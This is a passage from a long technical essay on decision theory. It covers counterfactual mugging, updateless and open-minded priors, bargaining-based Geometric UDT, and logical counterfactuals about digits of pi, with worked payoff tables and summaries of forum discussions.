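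If accidents happen 1 per cent of the time, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 per cent of the time. Causal smoke-lovers would smoke whenever they could. The hunter would destroy just as many of them, and each would be 10 better off.

Demski argues that updateless reasoning doesn't help here because the robots' beliefs already leave out which type they are, so they have no state of greater ignorance to reason from, or at least no useful one. If he is right, none of the candidate priors will solve the problem, because it doesn't come from anything the robots have observed.

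One commenter replied that the robots' calculation is inconsistent, because a smoke-lover gives some probability to being the other type but values every outcome as a smoke-lover would. The commenter also reversed the example. Suppose the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is about to destroy, −90 to a smoke-lover that will survive, and −100 to the other type. Not smoking is worth 0 to everyone. The hunter destroys all smoke-lovers, so they ought to smoke. An evidential smoke-lover does, because smoking shows that it is a smoke-lover and so about to be destroyed. A causal smoke-lover gives itself a 0.5 probability of being destroyed, calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains.

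Demski called this an excellent example. Another commenter defended the causal robot, arguing that it is right to be cautious when it doesn't know its own type, and that the evidential robot succeeds only by using information that leaks from its own calculations.

A different reply was that a robot could adopt as its policy a program that consults its real utility function. The commenter thought both types might then turn themselves into causal agents. Demski answered that robots that dislike smoking would not want this because, as far as they know, their successors might love smoking. They would rather write their own tastes into their successors, but that would reveal their type. The commenter accepted the point.

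Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and that his conclusion may depend on the details of their ignorance. A robot that knew its own tastes would learn nothing new about its type by smoking, so a smoke-lover would smoke. A similar reply applies to the gene in the rigged-coin case. If the gene works only by giving people an urge to pay that they notice, an agent can choose a policy that covers both having the urge and not having it, and this choice need not be evidence of the gene. The objection is stronger if the gene influences which policy the agent chooses, as the robots' tastes do.

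## Should the prior ever be revised?

An updateless EDT agent never changes its prior. This costs the agent at most $100 in a single counterfactual mugging, but its losses have no limit if the predictor keeps returning.

### The same coin every week

Demski's 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a predictor that collects $100 from the agent and plans to return every week, forever, to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have simulated the agent facing these requests and paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the simulation gave up $100.

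The prior still gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. Demski discounts later money so that the totals stay finite. If each week's delay multiplies the value of a dollar by δ, a policy of paying in week n adds

0.5 × 10,000 × δⁿ⁻¹ − 0.5 × 100 × δⁿ⁻¹ = 4,950 × δⁿ⁻¹

to the agent's score. This is positive for every n, so skipping any week would lower the score and the best policy is to pay for ever. After a hundred weeks the agent has given away $10,000 and received nothing, but it has the same reason to pay as it had at the start.

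Demski suspects that many readers will feel foolish by then, but some commenters did not. Wei Dai wrote that UDT's behaviour here seemed fine to him, and another reader thought the deal looked like a good bet over fifty more years of life. At one request a week, that would mean risking $260,000 for an equal chance of $26 million. A third reader saw little difference between this predictor and one that turns up once and asks for a recurring payment.

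These readers have a point, because repetition adds no new argument. The $4,950 is as good a reason to pay in the hundredth week as in the first, so anyone who rejects it should have refused from the start. Demski later conceded that the example conveys his intuition only to people who already share it, and that Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward updating, makes a better case.

If a new coin is tossed each week for ten weeks, payers lose money overall only if all ten tosses land on the side that means they are asked to pay, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Most payers can therefore see the benefit in their own bank accounts, so Yudkowsky's argument from repeated play can give a reason to pay even to an agent that updates. With a single toss, the argument gives such an agent no reason to pay, because the agent knows it will gain nothing from later tosses.

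### Two ways to require learning

Demski proposes two conditions an agent might meet to learn from experience. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what P₀ would become if the agent updated it on everything observed up to time n.

*Learning-UDT*: for every n there is a time tₙ such that all the agent's decisions after tₙ maximise expected utility under Pₙ.

*Eventual Learning*: at each time t, the agent follows the policy that is best under P_f(t), where f(t) increases without bound.

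An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning may ignore an observation for a long time, but not forever. Suppose it waits 52 weeks before updating on anything. If it sees in week 1 that the coin landed on the paying outcome, it pays 52 times and then stops, losing $5,200 in total. On the reward outcome, it would have gained $520,000. Without discounting, the policy has an expected value of $257,400 under the original prior.

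When each round uses a new coin toss, the same agent pays every time the predictor asks. By the time the agent updates on one coin, the predictor has moved on to others, so the agent's working prior still gives the current coin a probability of 1/2. The agent has also learned from older rounds whether the predictor is honest and whether its coins are fair. Demski wants this combination, and would like a guarantee that an agent facing independent coins eventually learns to pay.

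Eventual Learning alone does not provide the guarantee, since f(t) = t also satisfies it. An agent with this f updates on everything immediately and refuses to pay, unless it treats this week's choice as evidence about later ones. Demski says that such an agent would also satisfy Learning-UDT. That seems wrong for fresh tosses under the definition as he later clarified it, because P₀ recommends paying on every toss, and an agent that always refuses never begins to follow that recommendation.

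Learning-UDT is stricter because the agent must end up agreeing with P₀ as well as with every later distribution. With fresh tosses, an agent that always pays satisfies this condition, because each Pₙ gives a probability of 1/2 to every coin after week n. With a single toss, no agent can satisfy it, because P₀ recommends paying for ever and P₁, which is updated on the result, recommends refusing for ever.

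| | One toss, weekly requests | Fresh toss each week |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | Pays for ever | Pays whenever asked |
| Eventual Learning with a 52-week delay | Pays 52 times, then refuses | Pays whenever asked |
| Learning-UDT | Impossible under this prior | Satisfied by paying whenever asked |

Learning-UDT is therefore largely a restriction on priors. Suppose that, according to the prior, the predictor will stop paying rewards after 100 weeks but keep making requests. P₀ then recommends paying 100 times and refusing afterwards, which eventually agrees with P₁. Demski suggests that agents with limited computing power might naturally have priors of this kind, because they can believe in only finitely many connections between possible worlds at a time. It is an open problem whether a prior can satisfy the condition and still be broad enough for learning, although he credits the pseudonymous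 researcher Diffractor with some progress.

### The cost of forgetting the prior

Eventual Learning makes the agent dynamically inconsistent. At the start, the agent's best plan is to pay forever, but it can foresee that it will abandon this plan after a year. If δ is 0.999, a commitment to keep paying after the first 52 weeks is worth about $4.7 million to the agent at the start, so it has a strong motive to turn itself into an agent that never updates. An agent that satisfies Learning-UDT with a suitable prior has no such motive, because it always follows P₀.

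The predictor could also take advantage of the delay by showing the agent the coin, waiting 53 weeks and only then asking for the money. The agent would refuse, so the predictor would owe it nothing on the reward outcome.

Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT avoids modifying itself either. That reply is weaker now, because under the fairness assumptions Demski and colleagues made in 2025, an agent with a fixed prior has no reason to change itself, while an agent that plans to forget its prior still has one.

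Demski's better reply concerns the prior itself. An imagined opponent tells him that UDT departs from the best play in the agent's actual situation only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that this is true only for someone who trusts the prior, because a good reason according to the prior may be a bad one if the prior is full of nonsense. But an agent with only P₀ to judge by will not notice the nonsense, so it needs some other ground for changing its prior.

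### Possibilities nobody had thought of

One such ground is the discovery that the prior left out a relevant possibility because the agent had not conceived of it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider this case in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They worry that an early artificial general intelligence might rush to commit itself before its rivals do, and only later think of something that would have changed its mind.

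Updating cannot add a possibility that the agent's prior left out. When Macé and colleagues' open-minded agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it replaces the whole prior. It works out what probabilities it should have assigned at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that revised prior, considering only policies consistent with what it has already done, since it cannot take back money it has paid. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan.

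The proposal gives a natural reading of Nesov's case. You never had a prior probability for the reward outcome, but you can ask what it should have been. If the answer is 1/2, you pay. The coin's result doesn't enter the revised prior, because it is ordinary evidence about possibilities you now have in mind. A closed-minded agent may have no plan for such a request, and Macé and colleagues acknowledge that closed-mindedness is not always well defined.

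Now suppose that an agent has resolved to pay and then, for the first time, thinks of No-mega, the being that rewards people who would have refused. A closed-minded agent still pays. An open-minded one has to decide how probable No-mega should have been compared with the original predictor. Macé and colleagues mention two principles it could use, and the principles disagree:

| Principle | Prior probability of No-mega | Score of paying | Score of refusing |
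|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the two beings as equally likely | 1/2 | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| Give No-mega a quarter of the weight for being more complex | 1/5 | $3,960 | $2,000 |

The agent breaks its resolution under the principle of indifference and keeps it under the principle that favours simplicity. Open-mindedness determines when the agent should reconsider, but what the agent should then decide depends mostly on a theory of priors, as Macé and colleagues acknowledge.

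Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule for such cases, preserves the ratios between the old probabilities. Several philosophers reject it as a general rule, because a new possibility can bear on how the old ones compare. For example, suppose you gave each outcome of the coin a probability of 1/2, and then realize that the coin might have two asking sides. If you should have given that possibility a probability of 1/5, the probability of the reward outcome falls to 0.4 and that of the asking outcome rises to 0.6. The ratio of reward to asking changes from 1:1 to 2:3, as it should. Paying still has a positive expected value, $3,940.

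An agent might try to avoid revising its prior by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". This might make it more cautious about binding itself, but it would not know whether the missing possibility rewards paying or refusing. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on agents that learn causal models, similarly distinguishes between knowing which models you are overlooking and knowing only that you are overlooking some. An agent could simply give the missing models a little probability only if it knew which ones they were.

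### Chicken against a crazy opponent

An open-minded agent may be vulnerable to others who choose what it thinks about. Macé and colleagues show this with the game of Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, after perfectly predicting how she will respond. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that she will dare (drive straight) whatever it does, and dares if it predicts that she will back down. A crazy opponent always dares.

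Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if they crash. Let p be the prior probability that the opponent is crazy. Her two serious policies do as follows:

| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the opponent dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should be ready to swerve if p is above 1/10.

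Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She plans to dare, expecting every opponent to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her that the opponent might be crazy. If she is open-minded and thinks p should have been 1/5, she swerves, because the policy of daring has an expected utility of −2 once crashes with crazy opponents are included. But a normal opponent can predict this and dare so that she will think of the crazy type and back down. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

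Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also be immune to this sort of exploitation. They define a second kind of open-minded agent, which refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would make it exploitable. That agent would dare here and accept an expected utility of −2 under its revised prior. They think this puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

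Their preference is reasonable. If Alice had known about crazy opponents from the beginning and given them a probability of 1/5, she would also have planned to swerve, and a normal opponent would also have dared. So open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. But this defence depends on 1/5 being a sound prior. If seeing an opponent dare could raise p, opponents would have a reason to behave as strangely as possible, and Alice would in effect be updating.

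The predictor in counterfactual mugging could use the same trick. Before asking for $100, it might honestly remark that a being like No-mega is conceivable. An agent that thinks both beings should have been equally likely will refuse, and the predictor will never pay it $10,000. Against this predictor, the remark costs the agent $4,950 in expectation. The agent has still done the right thing by its revised prior, because refusing gains more from No-mega than it loses to the predictor.

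Macé and colleagues list three reasons an open-minded agent might want to close its mind. Reconsidering could take too much computation, the agent might expect to acquire beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or other agents might treat a closed-minded policy differently because it is easier to simulate. The last reason could matter to a predictor of modest ability.

### Not knowing which prior to endorse

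An agent might also revise its prior because it has thought harder about what priors should be like. One of the originators of open-minded updatelessness said in a comment on Demski's essay that they had this kind of reflection in mind, as well as the discovery of new possibilities. Demski makes such reflection central. He imagines that people have narrowed their own prior to two candidates and that an artificial agent could work out which is correct. If acting on a mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct one, people would surely want the agent to find out which one that is and change its behaviour. He adds that we are in the same position as the agent.

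His imagined opponent objects that an agent has to regard its own beliefs as the best available. Demski answers that this holds only against rival beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are better than hers without knowing what they are. In symbols, she may have

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y,

which means that if she learned that Bob gave X a probability of y, she would do so too. The opponent replies that this is ordinary updating and calls for no change of prior. Demski's rejoinder is that Alice can follow the formula only if she can represent all the beliefs Bob might have, and these may be too large to fit inside her own.

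For small problems, the opponent of revision is right. Suppose an agent thinks the correct prior probability of the reward outcome is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/1,000, and expects to find out which before the predictor asks for payment. Paying in both cases is worth about $2,430. Paying only if it learns that the probability is 1/2 is worth 0.5 × 4,950 = $2,475. An agent that never changes its mixed prior therefore adopts the second policy, and so already uses what it learns. Cousin_it made this objection to Demski with an example about two envelopes. One contains $100, and opening the other costs $10,000. If a long calculation would show which is which, an updateless agent runs the calculation when it has time and otherwise leaves both envelopes alone.

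Demski replied that such examples work only if what happens in one possible world does not matter in another. Suppose that, in the world where 1/2 is correct, the predictor rewards only agents that would have paid even after concluding that 1/1,000 was correct. Paying only in the favourable case now scores −$25, while paying in both cases still scores $2,430. The fixed-prior agent pays even when it has found that it should refuse under the prior it endorses.

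Demski's own example, in *Geometric UDT* (2025), is an artificial agent that does not know whether people value rainbows or puppies. The two are equally likely, and the agent will soon be able to tell which is true. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Demski calls a set of values a "nosy neighbor" if it also applies to what happens in possible worlds where people value something else.

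| Policy | Values count one world | Values count both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever people do not value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, a fixed prior leads the agent to learn what people want and provide it. In the right-hand column, the agent makes rainbows even after discovering that people value puppies.

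One commenter thought this was the correct answer, because if both sets of values care about both worlds equally, it makes no difference which world is actual, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed that the agent should make rainbows if the even split describes what people want. If it describes their ignorance of what they want, he thought they should prefer a method that does well by their true values, whatever those are. He also said that the problem can be restated as uncertainty about the correct prior. The disagreement would then be about whether a prior expresses how much an agent cares about each possible world, in which case the agent has no error to correct, or is the agent's best attempt at a standard it could get wrong.

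Another commenter doubted that uncertainty about priors could separate safe updates from unsafe ones, because a predictor might punish an agent for revising the prior it endorses, as it might for any other update. Demski was willing to assume that no such predictors exist when proving theorems. For repeated offers, he suggested accepting some and refusing others to get part of the benefit of each approach. The commenter replied that each request still forces a choice between the two. That is true, but a rule for dividing up the requests would at least limit what the agent can lose.

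### Bargaining between the two outcomes

Demski found one such rule in an idea suggested by Garrabrant and Diffractor. The agent treats the possible outcomes as parties to a bargain instead of averaging over them. In his example, the agent starts with $500 and the predictor will make five requests about a single toss. The agent accepts the number of requests that maximises the product of its final wealth on the two outcomes. This is John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem when both parties would have nothing without an agreement.

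| Requests accepted | Wealth on the reward outcome | Wealth on the asking outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. With a fixed even prior and utility linear in dollars, it would pay all five times, and its average final wealth would be $25,250 instead of $10,400.

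The example is weaker than it looks. Maximising the product of two numbers is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so an ordinary updateless agent with a fixed even prior would also pay exactly twice if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. The result may show only that losing one's last $100 hurts more than losing the first. Repetition does not matter either, since the same agent would accept a single request for $200 with a $20,000 reward and reject one for $500 with a $50,000 reward.

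The assumption that both parties would otherwise have nothing is also doubtful, because the party asked to pay can keep its $500 by refusing. Demski acknowledges the underlying problem that this party only loses by paying and the other party has nothing to offer it. He asks the reader to imagine that the payments are part of some larger bargain.

*Geometric UDT* replaces this sketch with an explicit rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses Hᵢ and takes as its fallback π_b the policy that an updating agent would follow. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

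Πᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)],

the product of every hypothesis's gain over the fallback. A reader pointed out that two losses would multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude policies under which any hypothesis loses. With that correction it deals with nosy values. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0, when the fallback gives it 90, so the agent cannot choose that policy.

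In counterfactual mugging, however, where the fallback is to refuse, the rule may lead the agent to refuse from the start. If the two coin results are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, so the agent never pays, and it no longer makes the two payments in the earlier example. If a single hypothesis covers both results of a fair coin, the expected gain from paying is $4,950 and the agent pays. Whether the agent pays therefore depends on how it divides up its prior. Demski suggests giving each hypothesis an influence that depends on its probability. This would make the division matter less in general, but it doesn't help here, because a hypothesis under which paying can only lose money rules out payment whatever its weight.

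The rule works better when each side has something to trade. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that updates and regards its responses to heads and tails as independent will refuse to pay on either result. A policy of paying on either result gains $9,900 however the coin lands, so the bargain succeeds.

No-mega is harder to accommodate. If it forms a separate hypothesis, it already gets its $10,000 prize under the fallback of refusing, and would lose the prize if the agent paid. It can therefore block payment even with a prior probability of one in a billion, which would have made it irrelevant under a fixed prior. The lizards have the same veto, although Demski had hoped in 2024 that bargaining might justify giving such "greedy" worlds less influence.

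Demski points to a related defect. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities, no policy can improve on the fallback for both. The product is zero even for a change that helps every other hypothesis and leaves these two unaffected. A very broad prior might contain an opposite for every hypothesis. He suggests that the agent may have to bargain only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, but he gives no rule for choosing its members. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

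## What does the predictor predict when the coin is a digit of pi?

In every version so far, the agent could not have worked out the result of the toss before learning it. Nesov followed his original puzzle with a version that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. The predictor tells you it has just found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Since 8 is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have agreed to pay given an even digit. Your answer will have no other effect.

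In logical counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for money if the digit is even and decides whether to give the reward if it is odd. Nesov intended the case to destroy the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise. Someone who has not computed the digit knows as little about whether it is even or odd as about how a hidden coin landed, and can plan for both results.

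A new difficulty appears when the digit is on the reward side. The 10,001st digit is 5, so a predictor using that digit has to decide whether you would have paid if the digit had been even. With a coin, the predictor can describe a consistent world in which the coin lands the other way and work out what you would do there. But no consistent world has an even 10,001st digit. If you add the statement that this digit is even to ordinary arithmetic, you can prove a contradiction and therefore anything, including both that you pay and that you refuse. One commenter observed that you could also prove that the predictor would have given you every possible sum of money at once.

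Soares and Fallenstein meet the same problem when they ask what would follow if an algorithm produced an output that it does not in fact produce. They ask which laws of logic would fail and what else would change, and they are not sure these questions are meaningful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a form of EDT for agents that are part of the world they model, avoids such "logical counterfactuals" because nobody has yet defined them mathematically. An evidential agent does not need them to score its own policies, because it conditions on each policy instead. But the predictor here does need one, so changing the agent's decision theory does not remove the difficulty.

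*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) expresses the hope that an agent need not handle impossible suppositions in general, but only ask how a predictor's prediction would change if the agent's own algorithm had a different output. Logical counterfactual mugging also requires a supposition about pi.

The agent may have to make suppositions of its own before it can consider the predictor's. In the example in *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, the digit is the first digit of a tower of five 2s, each the exponent of the one below. The agent knows that this digit is 2. It can read the predictor's source code, but it cannot learn from the code what the world would be like if the first digit were odd. For all it knows, the predictor would not exist there. If the predictor did exist there and ran the same code, it would suppose, inside this imagined world, that the digit is even.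 Its forecast concerns the request the agent actually faces only if this second supposition exactly undoes the first.

### What the prediction could mean

The simplest way to give the prediction a definite meaning is to have the predictor predict what you would do if you were told that the digit was even and couldn't check. It can do this by running your decision procedure on that message, just as it would for a coin. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that the problem is well defined only on these terms. If you verify the digit before you decide, there is no answer to what you would have done after verifying that it was even, because you would have found that it was odd.

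Nesov instead describes a program that computes a digit of pi and hands over $100 if the digit is odd. When run on the 10,001st digit, it does so. But his predictor first edits the code, replacing the test for an odd digit with "false". The edited program keeps its $100, so the original receives nothing. Nesov thinks we do the same when we imagine an ordinary coin landing differently, since we replace the agent's knowledge of how it landed and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

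A third possibility is that the predictor simulates the whole agent, tells it that the digit is even, and lets it compute. Nothing interferes with the agent's arithmetic, so the simulated agent finds that the digit is odd.

These methods give different results for a policy that has no counterpart in the original puzzle. An agent with this policy, a "checker", computes the digit when the predictor asks for money and pays only if the digit is odd, which is the reward side. An honest predictor asks for money only when the digit is even, so a checker never actually pays, and its willingness to pay can matter only within a prediction.

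If the predictor simulates the agent and leaves its arithmetic intact, the checker does as well as anyone could. When the digit is even, the checker confirms this, refuses and keeps its $100. When the digit is odd, the simulated checker notices that the predictor's claim is false and pays, so the real checker receives $10,000. *Doubts about Updatelessness* finds the same behaviour in an idealised reasoner that has seen enough digits of a number to be nearly certain about distant ones. If the reasoner knows that a digit is one for which the predictor gives the reward, a policy of paying on the opposite observation costs it almost nothing, because it almost certainly won't make that observation. If it knows that the digit is one for which the predictor asks for money, it refuses.

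The checker fails if the predictor replaces the output of the checker's digit routine. The altered checker computes "even", finds no discrepancy in the request and refuses to pay, so the real checker gets nothing. The checker also fails if it has no chance to compute the digit, because it pays only when it finds a discrepancy.

In a fourth proposal, from the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the predictor compares the lengths of proofs. When the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both provable, and the predictor accepts whichever has the shorter proof. For an agent that always pays, a short inspection of its code proves the first statement. For a checker, the second statement can be proved by assuming that the digit is even, inferring that a correct routine will return an even digit, and concluding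 that the checker refuses. Proving the first statement for a checker requires computing the digit and finding that it is odd. If the digit is hard to compute, that proof is longer, so the predictor accepts the proof of refusal and the checker gets nothing.

In each cell of the following table, the first figure is the result when the digit is even and the second is the result when it is odd:

| What the predictor does | Always pay | Never pay | Pay only if one's own computation gives an odd digit |
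|---|---|---|---|
| Considers an agent that hears the false parity and cannot check | −$100, +$10,000 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Replaces the output of the agent's digit routine | −$100, +$10,000 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Simulates an agent that computes the true digit | −$100, +$10,000 | $0, $0 | $0, +$10,000 |
| Accepts the conditional with the shorter proof (hard digit, simple agent) | −$100, +$10,000 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

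Suppose the agent scores these policies while giving each parity a probability of 1/2, leaving aside whether it should keep that probability once it has done the computation. Always paying scores $4,950 in every row. Checking scores $5,000 if the predictor simulates the agent and nothing otherwise, so an agent that is unsure of the predictor's method stands to gain $50 and lose $4,950 by checking. If it gives probability s to the simulation, checking is better only when

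5,000s > 4,950,

that is, when s is above 0.99.

The checker also has to trust its own arithmetic more than the predictor's word, as one commenter pointed out. Suppose that the predictor certainly uses a simulation, but that the agent's computation gives the wrong parity with probability ε. The checker then sometimes pays when it shouldn't and sometimes misses the reward. Its score is

0.5 × (1 − ε) × 10,000 − 0.5 × ε × 100 = 5,000 − 5,050ε,

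which exceeds $4,950 only if ε is below about 1 per cent. Checking is therefore a clever response to one kind of predictor, and a poor policy for an agent with ordinary doubts about the predictor's methods or its own.

### Trouble with short proofs

The proof-length rule looks more principled than altering someone's code, but it works only when the agent's behavior is easier to prove than the digit's parity. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps to prove that an agent pays when asked, and only 50 to prove that the digit is odd. Anyone who assumes that the digit is even can then reach a contradiction in about 50 steps, and from it derive either that the agent pays or that it doesn't. Which of these two proofs is shorter will depend on trivial details of notation, and an agent that would certainly pay may lose $10,000 as a result. A commenter asked why the agent should suffer for this. Another suggested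 that a logical coin may, by definition, have to be harder to settle than simple statements about the agent. That would exclude the bad cases, but a fact that serves as a coin for a simple agent may then not serve as one for a complicated agent.

Proof lengths also depend on the axioms. Adding a theorem as an axiom shortens every proof that uses it, so two predictors with the same beliefs about arithmetic but different axioms could disagree about what the agent would have done.

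*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* nevertheless gives a reason to favour short proofs. Some proofs about what an agent's action would lead to seem spurious because they simulate the agent in full, establish that it will not take the action, and then derive absurdities from the supposition that it does. These proofs tend to be longer than natural-seeming ones. The workshop participants had first tried defining "A implies B" to mean that the most nearly consistent theory containing A also contains B. They gave this up because the standard axioms of arithmetic would then imply both that those axioms are consistent and that they are not.

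Their replacement gives each conditional a weight that falls with the length of its proof, then scales the weights so that they sum to 1. They devised it for an agent's suppositions about its own acts, but a predictor could use it too. If each extra symbol halves a proof's weight, and the shortest proofs that the agent pays and that it refuses have 30 and 40 symbols, the predictor's probability of payment is

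2⁻³⁰ / (2⁻³⁰ + 2⁻⁴⁰) ≈ 0.999.

This removes the sudden switch that occurs when two proofs have nearly the same length, but the weights are no less sensitive to the choice of axioms.

A predictor can avoid false suppositions if it makes its prediction before it knows the digit. One commenter imagines that on the first day nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about the ten-billionth digit of pi, but later everybody does. On the first day, the predictor writes down the probability that the agent will pay, given that the digit is on the asking side. Later, if the digit is on the reward side, it hands over the prize with that probability. The predictor doesn't deceive anyone or tamper with anyone's arithmetic. It conditions on a possibility that is still open to it, as an evidential agent does. The always-payer again expects $4,950. The checker gets nothing, because the predictor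 knows that on the asking side the computation will agree with the request and the checker will refuse to pay.

This seems the cleanest version of the puzzle, but it changes Nesov's story, in which the predictor already knows the digit when it considers what the agent would have done.

### Would you pay if 1 were even?

Wei Dai begins his objection to Nesov by replacing "the 10,000th decimal digit of pi" with easier mathematics, first "the 10,000th positive integer", then "the smallest non-negative integer", and finally "0". If you would no longer pay, you have to explain what is special about pi, since the problem lets you compute the digit anyway. If you would still pay, you or the predictor must work out what you would do if 0 were odd.

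Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what a given program would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were even. The predictor's answer will be more or less arbitrary and will depend on how someone wrote the predictor. An agent that knew the predictor's source code and wanted the prize enough would rewrite itself in whatever way made the predictor conclude that it would pay. Dai inferred that if such problems count as fair tests, no decision procedure can pass them all without wanting to change itself. He exempted the version in which the predictor works out what you would do if told the false parity, because running your code on that message gives a definite result.

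Nesov replied that the cases differ in how locally an agent represents the fact. When an agent learns about a coin by observation, one can find where the information enters and trace its effects. This is a step harder for a digit of pi, but the digit has little to do with the rest of what the agent knows, and everything the agent believes about it may come from a single routine, so one can vary that routine's output and see what follows. The parity of 1 affects far more of the agent's thinking, and changing it there would be difficult and quite unintuitive. Nesov saw this as a difference of degree and was prepared to extend the idea from coins to digits, and from digits to more pervasive facts.

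A good test of this reply, raised in the discussion, is to ask what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit will add 30 and 8 and get 38. A machine that multiplies in binary may never look up 3 × 3, so its calculation may have no step for the supposition to change. Nesov asked in response, "Which 3*3?" In his view, the question has meaning only when it refers to some part of a particular calculator.

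That account is reasonable for a program with a single, clearly labelled routine. But accepting it means granting much of Dai's point, because the answer depends on how the calculator is built, and an agent may have no single part that represents the digit. Nesov noted that the routine might be buried in obfuscated code rather than appear as a separate expression. He hoped that the meaning of the problem would identify it, since an agent that considers the digit's parity must use something to represent that parity.

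*Doubts about Updatelessness* shows how the predictor's choice of what to alter can decide who wins. Two agents know that a digit is on the reward side. One of them computes it in an obscure way that the predictor fails to alter. In the altered world, this agent still believes the truth, recognises that something is wrong and pays, so the real agent gets the reward. The predictor does alter the other agent's computation, so that agent refuses to pay in the altered world and the real one gets nothing. The two agents would behave alike in any real encounter. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair because it rewards the way an agent thinks, a kind of problem that the fairness assumption of Demski and colleagues was designed to exclude.

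Altering every relevant computation may not be possible either. An agent might compute the digit by several methods, estimate it by random sampling, and use a routine that reports an error if anything changes its intermediate results. To keep the counterfactual consistent, the predictor would have to falsify whatever those methods rely on, then whatever that relies on, until it had altered most of mathematics. *Doubts about Updatelessness* compares this to asking what an algorithm that uses a standard matrix decomposition would do if that decomposition did not exist.

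One commenter turned this into a strategy. The agent runs a proof search in an isolated part of itself, looking for a contradiction in its current beliefs about the digit, and pays only if it finds one. An easier version is to compute the digit by two unrelated formulas and pay only if they disagree. In a real encounter they agree, and the agent keeps its money. If the predictor alters only one of them, the altered agent sees a disagreement and pays, so the real agent gets $10,000 without paying anything. If the predictor alters both, this agent does no better than an ordinary checker.

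Martín Soto's draft *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023), which a commenter quotes under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, says we lack a principled way to identify which part of a computation corresponds to computing the parity. Another participant answered that some part obviously does, so the idea must be meaningful at least in principle. That is plausible for a pocket calculator, but less obvious for a mind in which the same knowledge also supports many other beliefs. Even if the predictor knew that such a part existed, it would still need a way to determine where that part ends.

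Dai also suggested a way to accept Nesov's verdict without supposing that mathematics could have been different. An agent whose routine has just returned "even" can wonder whether the digit really is even or whether the agent itself is an altered copy inside the predictor's calculation. If it can't tell, it should act as though it did not know the digit, and pay. This is the earlier argument that you might be the prediction, except that you are uncertain about your code rather than your location. It applies only if the predictor runs an altered copy, because a predictor that compares proofs creates no copy that the agent could be.

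### Who chose the digit?

All these problems disappear if the predictor chooses the digit's position at random. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide between the 10,000th digit and the 10,001st. If the coin selects the 10,000th, the digit is even and the predictor asks for $100. If the coin selects the 10,001st, the predictor must work out what you would have done had the coin selected the 10,000th. It can do this without assuming any false mathematics, because the 10,000th digit really is 8. Nesov points out that the random position now has exactly the same role as the coin in the original problem.

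A checker gains nothing here, because in the situation the predictor considers, the checker computes the 10,000th digit, correctly finds that it is even, and refuses. The payoffs are the same as in ordinary counterfactual mugging, even for an agent that has always known both digits. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed a variant with a single digit, in which the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether an even or an odd digit counts as the asking side. The agent can know the digit in this variant too, because the only uncertainty is about the toss.

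Without such a device, the predictor might have picked the digit because it was even. A reader of Nesov's post complained that a predictor who knew the 10,000th digit in advance could reliably extract money. It could make true statements about a thousand even digits, one at a time, and collect $100,000 from an agent that always pays, without ever risking a prize. The agent might reason that about half the digits of pi are even, but that frequency is irrelevant if the predictor offers the game only on even ones. Doing this with coins would require rigging them or discarding the unsuitable tosses, but a predictor can find as many even digits of pi as it wants.

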